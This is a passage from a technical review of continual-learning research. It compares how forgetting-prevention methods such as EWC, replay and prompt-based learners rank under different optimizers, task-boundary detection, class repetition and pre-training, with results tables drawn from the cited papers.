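Farquhar and Gal also explain why Permuted MNIST suits regularization methods. A network that has learned the digits 0 to 4 is very confident, and wrong, when it is first shown the digits 5 to 9. The entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, averaged 0.003, compared with 0.453 on digits with newly shuffled pixels. Confident mistakes produce large gradients that overwhelm the penalty on changing weights, while uncertain predictions produce small gradients. Making the penalty 10, 100 or 1,000 times stronger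 on Split MNIST did not help much, so the penalty probably also pushes in the wrong direction.

The choice of optimizer can also make a regularization method look better. In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained an unprotected network on Split MNIST with three standard optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. Their naive rehearsal is plain experience replay with a memory of about 1,100 images, which takes up the same space as the extra numbers that online EWC stores.

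| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, Adam | 93.46 | 55.16 | 19.71 |
| Unprotected, SGD | 97.98 | 63.20 | 19.46 |
| Unprotected, Adagrad | 98.06 | 58.08 | 19.82 |
| EWC (with Adam) | 97.70 | 58.85 | 19.80 |
| Naive rehearsal (with Adam) | 99.40 | 95.16 | 90.78 |

With separate heads, EWC beat the Adam baseline by 4.2 points, but plain stochastic gradient descent with no protection against forgetting beat EWC by 0.3 points. Hsu and colleagues add that EWC must be given the task boundaries, while Adagrad doesn't need them. In the class-incremental test, none of the optimizers or penalties got above chance on the old tasks, while rehearsal reached 91%.

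The effect also appears in recurrent networks trained on sequences. *Continual Learning for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) found that even naive training kept most earlier knowledge when each task had a separate head. It recommends against drawing general conclusions about a method from tests that supply task labels.

### Detecting a switch

When a method such as EWC isn't told where one task ends and the next begins, it needs another way to decide when to save its weights, such as watching the training loss. *Task-Free Continual Learning* (Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars, 2018) did this for memory aware synapses (MAS), a relative of EWC that rates a weight as important if small changes to it alter the network's output.

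The algorithm keeps the losses of the last five steps. When their mean and spread both fall below fixed thresholds, it treats this as a plateau in learning and updates the importance weights. It checks for another plateau only after a peak, when the mean loss rises more than one standard deviation above the mean of the last plateau. It does not estimate when the task changed. Because the earlier data are no longer available at the update, it computes importance on a memory of up to 100 examples, selected for having the highest loss.

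Aljundi and colleagues trained a network to recognize actors from six episodes of the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, shown in order, with and without a penalty that protects earlier learning. Without the penalty, accuracy rose by about 20% and then fell after the third episode. With it, accuracy kept improving and ended level with that of a network trained on the same data shuffled. When the network had no human labels, the penalty brought no advantage until the last episode. They acknowledge that the penalty can slow adaptation to new data. They chose the thresholds and other settings on the first episode, which was part of the stream. Because the experiments only compare training with and without the penalty, they don't show how detecting task changes would affect a ranking of different methods.

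The model's own uncertainty can also signal a task change. Farquhar and Gal found that VGR's uncertainty spiked at the start of each new task, so a threshold on the increase would reveal the boundary. They also measured how well uncertainty separates seen tasks from unseen ones, using the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. VGR scored 1 and VCL scored 0.76. VCL had forgotten some earlier tasks and was as unsure about them as about new ones, so this kind of detector works worst for the methods that forget most.

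*Bayesian change-point inference* replaces the fixed threshold with a probability. Let $h$ be the chance of a switch at any step, $p_{\text{old}}$ the probability of the new batch if the current task continues, and $p_{\text{new}}$ its probability under a task not yet seen. Then

$$P(\text{switch} \mid \text{batch}) = \frac{h\,p_{\text{new}}}{h\,p_{\text{new}} + (1-h)\,p_{\text{old}}}$$

The full method tracks a probability for every possible time since the last switch. Each new batch either extends that time by one step or resets it to zero, and later batches can revise an earlier judgment about whether a switch occurred. Neural networks give only rough estimates of $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$, which limits the method's accuracy.

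A *mixture that adds components* keeps one model per task found so far. It scores each existing model $k$ by $n_k\,p_k$, where $n_k$ is the number of batches already assigned to it and $p_k$ is the probability it gives the new batch. It scores an untrained model by $\alpha\,p_0$, where $p_0$ is the probability that model gives the batch and $\alpha$ sets how readily the mixture grows. If the untrained model scores highest, the mixture adds it. Otherwise, it assigns the batch to the existing model with the highest score. The mixture can therefore recognize a task that returns, which a change detector alone cannot do.

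All these detectors depend on a setting such as the loss threshold, $h$ or $\alpha$. Korte and colleagues point out that the experimenter has to supply this setting, and that different values lead to different detected boundaries in the same stream.

### Rare switches and false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 95% of switches and raises a false alarm at 5% of the other steps. In a stream of 1,000 steps where 2% are switches, it catches 19 of the 20 switches and raises 49 false alarms in the other 980 steps. Its *precision*, the share of alarms that are real, is 19/68, or 28%. If 10% of the steps are switches, it catches 95 and raises 45 false alarms, for a precision of 68%. The precision differs only because switches are more common in the second stream.

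Benchmarks usually have far fewer switches. The Split CIFAR-100 experiment above has 9 in 50,000 training steps, and this detector would raise about 2,500 false alarms there. Even with switches at 2% of steps, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% to reach 90% precision. A benchmark with frequent switches will therefore make detectors look more precise than they would be on a stream that rarely changes. Averaging the loss over a window reduces false alarms, and so does waiting for a peak between updates, as Aljundi and colleagues do, but both make the response slower.

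What an error costs depends on how a method uses the boundary:

| Method | After a false alarm | After a missed switch |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | It adds a penalty tied to half-trained weights, which slows the current task | The finished task gets no protection |
| LwF | It copies a half-trained model and gives new data less weight | The copy holds nothing about the finished task |
| Separate heads | One task's examples end up split between two heads | The new task overwrites the old task's head |
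| Replay, equal share per task | One task takes two shares of the memory | Two tasks compete for one share |
| Replay, random sample of the stream | No effect | No effect |
| Class averages on a frozen network | No effect | No effect |

In the 1,000-step stream with 20 switches, original EWC would store 68 penalties instead of 20, 49 of them from false alarms. With LwF, two false alarms before or during the third task cut the weight on new data from 1/3 to 1/5. Replay with a random sample loses nothing when the boundary signal is removed, so its rank can improve even if its score stays the same.

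### Streams without sharp boundaries

van de Ven and Tolias limited their three scenarios to streams with clear boundaries in training. The 2022 paper lifts this limit by separating the set of tasks from the order in which their data arrive. Observation $i$ at step $t$ comes from task $c$ with probability $p_c^{t,i}$:

$$e_t[i] \sim \sum_{c} p_c^{t,i}\, D_c$$

where $D_c$ is the data distribution of task $c$. If the probability jumps from 0 to 1, the boundary is sharp. If it rises slowly, the tasks overlap and no single step counts as the switch.

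The best-known benchmark of this kind is i-Blurry, from *Online Continual Learning on Class Incremental Blurry Task Configuration with Anytime Inference* (2021). It combines classes that appear in only one task with "blurry" classes that appear in every task. The learner is not told when the task changes and may be tested at any moment. *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* (2023) describes the usual settings, in which half of the classes are blurry and the blur level is 10. For CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, a blurry class then has 410 of its 500 images in its main task and 10 in each of the other nine.

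Final accuracy doesn't measure how well the model performs during training, so i-Blurry includes an any-time score, the area under the accuracy curve. *AIR* (2024) computes it by testing the model after about every 1,000 training examples and averaging the results. Suppose two methods both reach 60% on the last of four tests. One scores 30, 45, 55 and 60%, which averages 47.5%. The other updates its classifier only at the end and scores 20, 20, 20 and 60%, which averages 30%. The score therefore penalizes methods that wait for a task boundary before they consolidate.

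Overlapping tasks are not necessarily harder. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2022) tested four replay methods on CIFAR-10 at five levels of overlap, measured by the average number of different classes in each incoming batch. DER++ replays stored network outputs along with the examples. ER-ACE and ER-AML, the paper's own methods, change the loss on new examples so that new classes disturb the old ones less. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

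| Classes per batch | Experience replay | DER++ | ER-ACE | ER-AML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 20.3 | 32.8 | 34.0 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 31.1 | 36.2 | 40.4 |
| 3 | 26.3 | 31.4 | 36.8 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 31.1 | 37.3 | 41.7 | 47.6 |
| 5 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 44.5 | 47.9 |

Every method scored higher with the most overlap between tasks than with none, because a batch with more classes looks more like ordinary shuffled training. Experience replay scored 2.8 points above DER++ with sharp boundaries, 5 to 6 points below it at the three middle levels of overlap, and tied with it at the highest. ER-AML scored best at every level. None of the four methods needs a boundary signal, so the test doesn't show how blurred boundaries affect a method that does, such as EWC.

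In i-Blurry, every task has the same number of classes of each kind. *Online Class Incremental Learning on Stochastic Blurry Task Boundary* (Moon et al., 2023) introduced Si-Blurry, a version in which these numbers vary from task to task. Si-Blurry has become a common test for methods that work without task boundaries, including the prompt-based methods in *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) and *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026). Prompt-based methods leave a pre-trained network mostly unchanged and learn small extra inputs for it. *From Offline to Online Memory-Free and Task-Free Continual Learning via Fine-Grained Hypergradients* (2025) runs the same baselines with sharp and with Si-Blurry boundaries, at three learning rates each, so its results can show whether the ranking reverses when the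 boundaries change.

In the usual Si-Blurry settings, half of the classes are blurry, and the experimenter shuffles 10% of their images across tasks. If the classes are equally large, this moves at most 5% of all images out of their original task. A good result on Si-Blurry is therefore weak evidence that a method works on streams that change gradually throughout.

*Online Boundary-Free Continual Learning by Scheduled Data Prior* (Koh et al., 2023) removes the boundaries more thoroughly. In its main data stream, the frequency of each class follows a bell curve over time, and in another version the classes come back periodically. The usual forgetting score is calculated for each task, so the paper proposes one based on information theory instead. Its method beat earlier ones on both streams and on conventional separate tasks.

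In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports growing interest in agents that cannot observe task boundaries. Some researchers reserve the name "continual reinforcement learning" for that case and call other cases semi-continual.

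## When old tasks come back

A standard split benchmark puts each class in exactly one task, so a class never returns to the training data. Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues (2021) call this the no-repetition constraint in *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* They trace it to the convenience of reusing existing image datasets, which researchers first strung together and later split by class. The constraint also makes forgetting easier to measure, because later tasks cannot refresh earlier ones. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, from March 2026, still defines a class-incremental stream as one where a class never recurs after it disappears.

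Cossu and colleagues argue that robots, self-driving cars and financial models repeatedly encounter the same things, and that benchmarks without this repetition exaggerate forgetting and make replay look more necessary than it is. Their position paper has no experiments of its own and relies mainly on CRIB, a 2019 benchmark that shows a learner the same objects again from new angles. Even a little repetition helped on CRIB, and with more of it the learner's performance approached that of joint training. This result doesn't show whether repetition changes how methods rank.

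A replay method selects which old examples to mix into training, but the environment determines which old material reappears in the stream and when. If the stream already repeats old material, storing examples for replay should help less, and relearning quickly on each return should matter more.

### Plain training on long streams

Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues tested how much plain gradient descent retains when classes recur (*Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2022). They trained a single network on a sequence of tasks, each with a few classes drawn at random from a dataset, and tested it on all the classes. They ran 500 tasks on MNIST and similar datasets and 1,000 on harder ones. With two of CIFAR-10's ten classes in each task, a given class returns every five tasks on average.

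During the first tasks, the network could classify only the current classes, as in a split benchmark. Its accuracy on all classes rose over hundreds of tasks, and on MNIST most versions reached the level of joint training. The most reliable version used no momentum and blocked updates to the output units of absent classes. On subsets of CIFAR-100, classes that appeared in more than one in ten tasks reached over half the accuracy of joint training, which itself scored only 40% on the full dataset.

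Accuracy also depended on which classes appeared in the same task. It was lower when Lesort and colleagues allowed only some of the possible pairs of classes to share a task. As in the class-incremental tests of the previous section, a network cannot learn to separate classes it never trains on together.

These experiments show that the lower baseline rises with repetition. They include no regularization methods, so they can't show whether repetition changes the ranking of the main method families.

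### From no repetition to full repetition

Hemati, Cossu and colleagues (2023) compared the families directly in *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition*. They divided CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of 200 object classes, into a fixed number of tasks and varied how many classes each task contained. The stream used every image exactly once, so a class that returned brought new images. The settings ranged from each class appearing in a single task to every task containing every class. The last setting is close to ordinary shuffled training in instalments.

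Replay performed best without repetition. Its lead shrank as repetition increased, but the other methods needed a lot of repetition to catch up. On TinyImageNet, LwF closed the gap quickly and then overtook replay, but Hemati and colleagues report that this did not happen on CIFAR-100. EWC gained little. They tried four penalty strengths, and the weakest worked best, while strong penalties reduced EWC's performance to the level of naive fine-tuning. All these results are averages over three seeds.

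They also ran a stream of 500 tasks in which each class, after its first appearance, had a 20% chance of appearing in any later task. Replay stayed ahead of naive fine-tuning, but its lead shrank from about 25 points after 100 tasks to about 7 after 500.

A competition at the 2023 CVPR computer-vision conference produced a clearer reversal. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2024) describes its streams of 50 tasks with 2,000 CIFAR-100 images each. The rules forbade contestants to store images. The finalists' ensembles, which combine many networks trained on different but overlapping sets of classes, beat all the baselines on streams with repetition but lost to plain experience replay on streams without it.

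The design of one finalist, HAT-CIR, suggests why. HAT-CIR trains a new pair of networks on every task and scores a class by averaging the most recent networks that have seen it. If classes never return, only one pair has seen each class, so there is nothing to average across tasks. The comparison with replay is also uneven, because replay stores images, which the contest rules forbade.

Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2025), in *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection*, found the same dependence in Horde, a method that also stores no images. Horde keeps several frozen networks and needs the average features of every class in each of them. If a newer network has not seen a class, Horde has to estimate that class's averages until the class returns and it can measure them. Horde was competitive without repetition and the best of the compared methods with it.

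### The same data in five orders

Those comparisons change the contents of each task along with the amount of repetition. In *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition*, Erden (2026) kept the data fixed and changed only their order. The stream had 200 blocks of five MNIST images. Each block came from one class, and each class had twenty blocks. In the cyclic order, the ten classes recurred in a fixed sequence. The shuffled order drew a new sequence for each cycle, and the permuted order mixed all the blocks at random. In the long-gap order, each class disappeared for about 45 blocks at a time. In the blocked order, a class never returned once its blocks had ended.

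The table gives final accuracy in percent over ten seeds. DER++ replays from a memory of 80 images. The expert model adds a separate sub-network when the input looks unfamiliar. The Modeller is Erden's own method, which builds a network of shape features without gradients or stored images.

| Method | Cyclic | Shuffled | Permuted | Long gap | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 91.1 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 87.6 | 75.4 |
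| SI | 87.9 | 85.9 | 82.9 | 61.9 | 10.4 |
| Modeller | 87.4 | 85.9 | 84.5 | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| MAS | 86.5 | 86.3 | 83.2 | 53.4 | 10.6 |
| *Naive fine-tuning* | 66.1 | 65.1 | 58.4 | 18.0 | 10.0 |
| Expert model | 60.7 | 59.7 | 54.0 | 48.9 | 35.0 |

Every method scored lower when classes stopped returning. DER++ came first under all five orders, but the ranking of the other methods changed. Kendall's tau between the cyclic and blocked rankings of these six methods is 0.33, with five pairs of methods switching places. Two of those switches involve near-ties, and the other three all involve the expert model, which trailed SI, MAS and naive fine-tuning by 5 to 27 points in the cyclic order and beat them by more than 24 in the blocked order.

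In the table, repetition also reduces the benefit of protection against forgetting for replay, but not consistently for SI. Replay's lead over naive fine-tuning was 65 points in the blocked order and 25 in the cyclic one. SI's lead was close to zero when classes never returned, 44 points with long gaps, and 22 in the cyclic order. In this test, a regularization method can't retain a class by itself, but it can slow forgetting enough for the next visit to build on what is left. Its advantage is therefore largest at an intermediate amount of repetition.

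The experiment used only 1,000 training images of cleanly drawn digits. Erden tuned the baselines on the test images and let them train on each block twenty times, which favours them over the Modeller. On a harder set of 26 handwritten letters, the Modeller outperformed the four other methods tested under all five orders, but that comparison did not include replay.

Erden varies only the spacing of the classes and keeps the switches between them sudden. This design comes close to the controlled comparison that Korte and colleagues found missing from benchmarks.

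### Remembering quickly instead of never forgetting

SI and the Modeller had almost the same final score in the cyclic order, but SI forgot much more between visits to a class. Erden measured what share of a class's accuracy right after training remained when the class next returned. Over each class's first three visits, SI kept 29% and the Modeller 89%. SI regained the lost accuracy each time a class returned, so the final score doesn't show the forgetting.

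Whether that is a failure depends on the goal. In *Task Agnostic Continual Learning via Meta Learning*, He, Sygnowski and colleagues (2019) proposed judging a learner by how quickly it recovers an old task (*faster remembering*) instead of by its performance before any adaptation. They argue that forgetting in the usual sense is unavoidable in some streams. If the same image must be labeled 3 in one task and 7 in another, no fixed function from images to labels can serve both tasks, so the learner first has to work out which task it is in.

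He and colleagues separate adapting to the current task from learning the network's starting weights. At each step, their method takes the previous batch, whose correct labels are now available, and uses a few gradient steps to adapt the network to the current task. Slower updates improve the starting weights so that this short adaptation works for every task seen. To protect the starting weights, the method uses Bayesian gradient descent, a form of regularization that changes a weight less when its value is more certain and that needs no task boundaries.

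In one test, networks trained in sequence on five versions of MNIST, each with its labels shuffled differently, then saw each version again for ten steps. The proposed learners recovered nearly perfect accuracy one step after each switch, while Bayesian gradient descent alone and an unprotected network had to relearn each task from scratch. Recovery requires correct labels, and the learner still misclassifies the first batch after a switch because it has adapted to the previous task's data.

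Even with plain training, a network retains something from old tasks that speeds up relearning. Lesort and colleagues trained a network on five CIFAR-100 classes and then on a series of distracting tasks with scrambled pixels. Its accuracy on the first task collapsed, even when that task returned every five tasks. When they allowed one pass over the first task's data before testing, accuracy declined only slowly, and with regular revisits it rose over time.

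*Neural Subspace Reallocation* (2026) measures recovery directly, as the number of training batches a method needs to regain 97% of a task's original accuracy. Three tasks repeat in the order A, B, C for three rounds. The paper's method, which stores small trained add-ons to the network in a bank and reloads them, took 3.3 batches, while an EWC-inspired method took 14.8. A simple rotation policy took 4.1, too close to 3.3 to distinguish with three seeds. In a second test with five tasks, removing the bank raised the method's recovery time from 1.3 batches to 13.3, so the stored add-ons account for most of its speed.

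*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that a good agent can forget information that will not recur, and even information that will recur if the agent can relearn it quickly. In its experiments, forgetting was more useful in smaller networks because they have less room for both old and new information.

### Classes that seldom return

Real data streams rarely repeat everything equally often. Lesort and colleagues gave each CIFAR-100 class its own probability of appearing in a task and measured accuracy over the last 100 of 1,000 tasks.

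| Chance of appearing in a task | Standard network | Network 16 times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 41.4% | 45.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 15.4% | 32.0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Below 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Classes in the last row appeared less than once on average, so for many of them the network had nothing to forget. The third row is better evidence of forgetting, because those classes appeared between one and ten times and the network still forgot them almost completely. Extra width mainly helped the classes in the second row.

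Uneven repetition also distorts replay memories. Suppose a stream has 100 classes, of which 70 appear in every task and 30 appear in a tenth of them, and the memory holds 2,000 images. A random sample of the stream has the same imbalance, with about 3 images of each rare class and 27 of each common one. A class-balanced memory holds 20 of each. Hemati and colleagues proposed *frequency-aware replay*, which makes a class's share of the memory inversely proportional to the number of tasks in which it has appeared. In this example, it stores about 54 images of each rare class and 5 of each common one, since the common classes reappear in every task anyway.

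They tested the three memories on streams of this kind. The table shows accuracy in percent on all classes and on *absent classes*, which are previously seen classes missing from the current task. These are mostly the rare ones. ER-ACE is the replay method from the previous section that limits how much new classes disturb old ones.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 30% rare: absent | CIFAR-100, 30% rare: all | TinyImageNet, 10% rare: absent | TinyImageNet, 10% rare: all |
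|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 7.3 | 49.0 | 2.0 | 33.5 |
| Replay, random sample | 16.7 | 51.1 | 3.7 | 31.8 |
| Replay, class-balanced | 34.5 | 55.3 | 10.4 | 32.2 |
| Replay, frequency-aware | 44.7 | 57.8 | 22.0 | 33.0 |
| ER-ACE, frequency-aware | 65.3 | 58.8 | 37.6 | 24.3 |

On CIFAR-100, both scores rank these five methods in the same order. Of the ten methods tested on TinyImageNet, naive fine-tuning ranked first on all classes and last on absent classes, while frequency-aware ER-ACE ranked last on all classes and first on absent classes. On all classes, naive fine-tuning beat frequency-aware replay by only 0.5 points, about the size of the noise, but beat ER-ACE by 9 points.

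Lesort and colleagues used how often classes recur to save computation instead of memory. Their *frequency replay* rehearses only classes that appear between once in 10 and once in 100 tasks. Over 2,500 tasks, it made 5,320 class replays, compared with 193,445 for rehearsing every absent class. On TinyImageNet, it beat random replay with the same budget (p = 0.04, ten seeds). Part of the saving comes from deliberately not rehearsing the rarest classes.

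### When forgetting still matters

A forgetting benchmark is a poor guide when tasks return often, correct labels arrive with them and a few early mistakes do little harm. Under these conditions, a split benchmark penalises a method for forgetting that further training on the stream would soon reverse, and it overrates replay.

The easiest condition to overlook is whether old tasks come back with labels. In a split benchmark, old classes keep appearing at test time after their training data have stopped. A deployed classifier can face the same situation if users keep submitting old kinds of image that nobody labels any more. The learner then has no labeled examples to relearn from, and forgetting does as much harm as the benchmark implies.

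Rare tasks with high stakes are the other exception. As a rough model, the total harm from forgetting a task is $n \times r \times c$, where $n$ is the number of times the task returns, $r$ is the number of steps the learner needs to recover it each time, and $c$ is the harm from errors per step. Suppose a common task returns 200 times with a harm of 1 per step, and a rare one returns twice with a harm of 500 per step. If recovery takes 15 steps, the total harm is 3,000 for the common task and 15,000 for the rare one. Cutting recovery to 3 steps lowers these totals to 600 and 3,000, so the total for the rare task is still five times as large.

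Tscheschner and colleagues give industrial inspection as an example of natural repetition. Common defects recur throughout production, which helps the model remember them. But the model may forget a dangerous defect that appears once a year, and relearning it quickly doesn't help if the inspector must catch the first faulty part.

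## When the model is pre-trained

Most of the experiments described so far started from random weights, but practitioners usually start from a network already trained on a large general dataset, such as the labeled photographs of ImageNet. Pre-training raises nearly every score, changes the ranking of the methods and sometimes almost eliminates forgetting.

### Why good features leave less to forget

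An image classifier's lower layers turn an image into a feature vector, and its output layer turns that vector into a score for each class. A network that starts from random weights has to learn its features as the tasks arrive, and each task alters features that earlier tasks relied on. After good pre-training, images of a new class often already lie close together in feature space and apart from other classes. The learner then only has to record where each class lies.

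A pre-trained network still forgets earlier tasks if it goes on training in the ordinary way. In *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on Split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks. The network was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The table gives final average accuracy in percent.

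| What the learner does on each new task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trains the whole network | 33.61 |
| Freezes the features and trains the output layer | 17.72 |
| Freezes the features and stores class averages | 83.70 |
| *Joint training* | 90.85 |

The second and third rows use the same features, so the 66-point gap between them comes entirely from the classifier on top. An output layer that trains only on new classes learns to score them above the old ones. Class averages avoid this because learning later classes doesn't change them.

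Freezing also has a drawback. When Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2023) split CIFAR-100 accuracy into old and new classes in *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models*, the frozen network was more accurate than the fine-tuned one on all the earlier classes but less accurate on the newest.

### Pre-training helps some methods more than others

Lee, Zhong and Wang (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual Learning?*, ran the same methods starting from either random weights or a network pre-trained on ImageNet. They divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes, let the learner see each image once and gave the replay methods a memory of 1,000 images. The table shows accuracy in percent over three runs, with ranks in brackets.

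| Method | From scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | 25.80 (1) | 51.93 (2) |
| iCaRL | 14.26 (2) | 56.64 (1) |
| GDumb | 9.80 (3) | 46.76 (3) |
| Experience replay | 9.07 (4) | 43.69 (4) |
| LwF | 8.44 (5) | 23.40 (7) |
| MIR | 8.03 (6) | 42.02 (5) |
| GSS | 6.86 (7) | 25.59 (6) |
| A-GEM | 3.00 (8) | 4.72 (9) |
| EWC++ | 1.00 (9) | 5.36 (8) |

SCR combines replay with a loss that pulls images of the same class together, and iCaRL combines replay with distillation. GDumb stores images during the stream and trains on them only at the end. MIR and GSS are replay methods with their own rules for choosing examples, and EWC++ is an online version of EWC.

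SCR, the published winner, led iCaRL by 11.5 points when the model was trained from scratch but trailed it by 4.7 after pre-training. The rest of the ranking held up fairly well. Four of the 36 pairs of methods swapped places, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.78. Pre-training also widened the gap between LwF and experience replay from 0.6 points to 20.

SCR lost its lead on Mini-ImageNet as well, where iCaRL rose from 11.61% to 72.40% and SCR from 33.87% to 67.94%. On CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, SCR stayed ahead by about 3 percentage points.

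Lee and colleagues suggest that methods gain more from pre-training when they constrain the weight updates less. Consistent with this, experience replay gained more than LwF and EWC++. But iCaRL gained the most, even though it uses distillation, which constrains the updates. The pre-trained runs also used a wider network and enlarged images, so some of each gain may come from those changes.

Pre-training increased forgetting scores for several methods. The score for EWC++ rose from 2 points with training from scratch to 89 after pre-training, even though its final accuracy improved. The from-scratch score was low because the model had only 1% accuracy on 100 classes, which is chance level, so it had learned nothing it could forget.

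The choice of pre-trained model can also change how methods rank. With a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) pre-trained on ImageNet labels, iCaRL reached 59.20% and experience replay about 51%. With a ResNet-50 from CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions, iCaRL fell to 26.05%, while experience replay scored 52.31%.

Lee and colleagues then built a baseline from plain experience replay, the ImageNet ResNet-50 and 30 extra passes over the stored images after the stream ended. It scored 65.35% on CIFAR-100, ahead of iCaRL at 59.20% and SCR at 46.22%. The lead is inflated because iCaRL and SCR didn't get the extra passes in this comparison.

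### Class averages against learned prompts

If a frozen network with class averages scores 83.70%, a method that adapts the network has to score higher to justify the adaptation. In *Simpler is Better*, Pelosin (2022) questioned the value of adaptation, mainly in prompt-based methods, using a similar baseline that never updates a weight. The first prompt-based method, Learning to Prompt (L2P), keeps a pool of prompts (small learned inputs) and picks the ones that best match each image.

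Janson and colleagues compared class averages with L2P and with experience replay on four benchmarks. All three used the same pre-trained transformer. Replay stored 50 images per class, except on ImageNet-R, where it stored 5,000 in total.

| Benchmark | Class averages | L2P | Experience replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | 83.70 | 83.83 | 82.53 |
| CORe50 | 83.23 | 78.33 | 80.1 |
| 5-datasets | 79.84 | 81.14 | 84.26 |
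| ImageNet-R | 55.56 | 61.57 | 65.18 |

CORe50 shows 50 objects in eleven settings, eight for training and three for testing. 5-datasets presents five unrelated image collections in sequence, and ImageNet-R contains familiar objects as cartoons, graffiti and origami. Class averages tied with L2P on the first benchmark and scored highest on CORe50. They came last on 5-datasets and ImageNet-R, where the images are more varied.

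Zhou and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on seven datasets and added two newer prompt methods. DualPrompt adds prompts that all tasks share, and CODA-Prompt uses a weighted combination of prompts instead of selecting a few. The last column shows their own method, APER, which tunes small add-on layers on the first task only, then freezes everything and computes class averages from the original and adapted features together. Scores are final accuracy in percent.

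| Dataset | Class averages | L2P | DualPrompt | CODA-Prompt | APER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.26 | 79.93 | 81.15 | 81.96 | 85.15 |
| CUB-200 | 86.73 | 56.25 | 66.54 | 73.37 | 86.73 |
| ImageNet-R | 54.55 | 59.22 | 55.22 | 55.08 | 64.33 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.44 | 38.48 | 42.68 | 36.47 | 49.57 |
| ObjectNet | 53.59 | 52.19 | 49.33 | 53.29 | 55.24 |
| OmniBenchmark | 73.15 | 64.69 | 65.52 | 68.09 | 74.37 |
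| VTAB | 84.38 | 77.10 | 81.23 | 83.02 | 84.35 |

Class averages beat all three prompt methods on five of the seven datasets, by 13 points or more on CUB-200. The prompt methods won on ImageNet-R, and CODA-Prompt led by 0.7 points on CIFAR-100. All methods used one shared class order, so gaps of a point or less mean little.

In APER's experiments, adapting the model a little instead of keeping its features frozen added almost 10 points on ImageNet-R and nothing on CUB-200 or VTAB. Adaptation can also lower accuracy. A version of APER that fine-tuned the whole network on the first task scored 48.34% on ObjectNet, 5 points below a classifier that used plain class averages.

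It is partly clear why the prompts add so little. *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-Free* (2024) examined methods that choose a prompt for each image and found that, with naive training, the prompts become nearly identical. In effect, the network gets one light adjustment for all tasks. The methods worked because of this collapse, and attempts to make the prompts more specific to each task tended to lower accuracy. Tuning is another reason for doubt. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (Cha and Cho, 2024) found that most recent methods, with or without pre-training, miss their published accuracy when researchers tune them on different data (covered in a later section).

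### Random features, and one class at a time

Frozen features may succeed because pre-trained features are very good or because continual learners are very bad at improving features. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) tested the second possibility in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* by removing pre-training. Their method, RanDumb, learns no features.

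RanDumb multiplies an image's raw pixels by a fixed set of random numbers and takes sines and cosines of the results, which gives about 25,000 features $\phi(x)$. It then assigns the image to the class $i$ whose average $\bar\mu_i$ is nearest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_i \; (\phi(x) - \bar\mu_i)^\top S^{-1} (\phi(x) - \bar\mu_i)$$

The matrix $S$ is the covariance of the features. Dividing by it stops a few widely varying or correlated features from dominating the distance. The method needs one pass over the data, stores no images and updates only the averages and $S$.

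In the comparison below, each task contains one class and the learner sees each image once. PEC was the strongest earlier method. VAE-GC trains deep networks throughout the stream, and experience replay stores 500 images.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanDumb | 98.3 | 55.6 | 28.6 | 17.7 |
| PEC | 92.3 | 58.9 | 26.5 | 14.9 |
| VAE-GC | 84.0 | 42.7 | 19.7 | 12.1 |
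| Experience replay | 84.4 | 40.6 | 12.5 | 5.7 |
| *Joint training, one pass* | 98.3 | 74.2 | 33.0 | 25.3 |

Random features beat the previous winner on three of the four datasets. Removing either step of the method lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, to 12.0% without the covariance matrix and to 19.0% without the random features.

The result reflects the test more than the quality of random features. Even joint training reaches only 33% on CIFAR-100, because one pass over small images is too little for a network to learn good features from scratch. More memory also changes the ranking. When Prabhu and colleagues compared RanDumb with methods that store 1,000 images, GDumb beat it on CIFAR-10 by 61.2% to 55.6%.

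They then replaced the random features with those of a pre-trained vision transformer and kept the same classifier. Prompt methods collapsed on this stream, which began with two classes and added one per task. The table compares their CUB-200 scores with those of Zhou and colleagues, whose tasks had ten classes each.

| Method | 10 classes per task | 1 class per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 13.96 | 1.0 |
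| L2P | 56.25 | 1.4 |
| DualPrompt | 66.54 | 0.9 |
| CODA-Prompt | 73.37 | 1.9 |
| Class averages | 86.73 | 84.8 |

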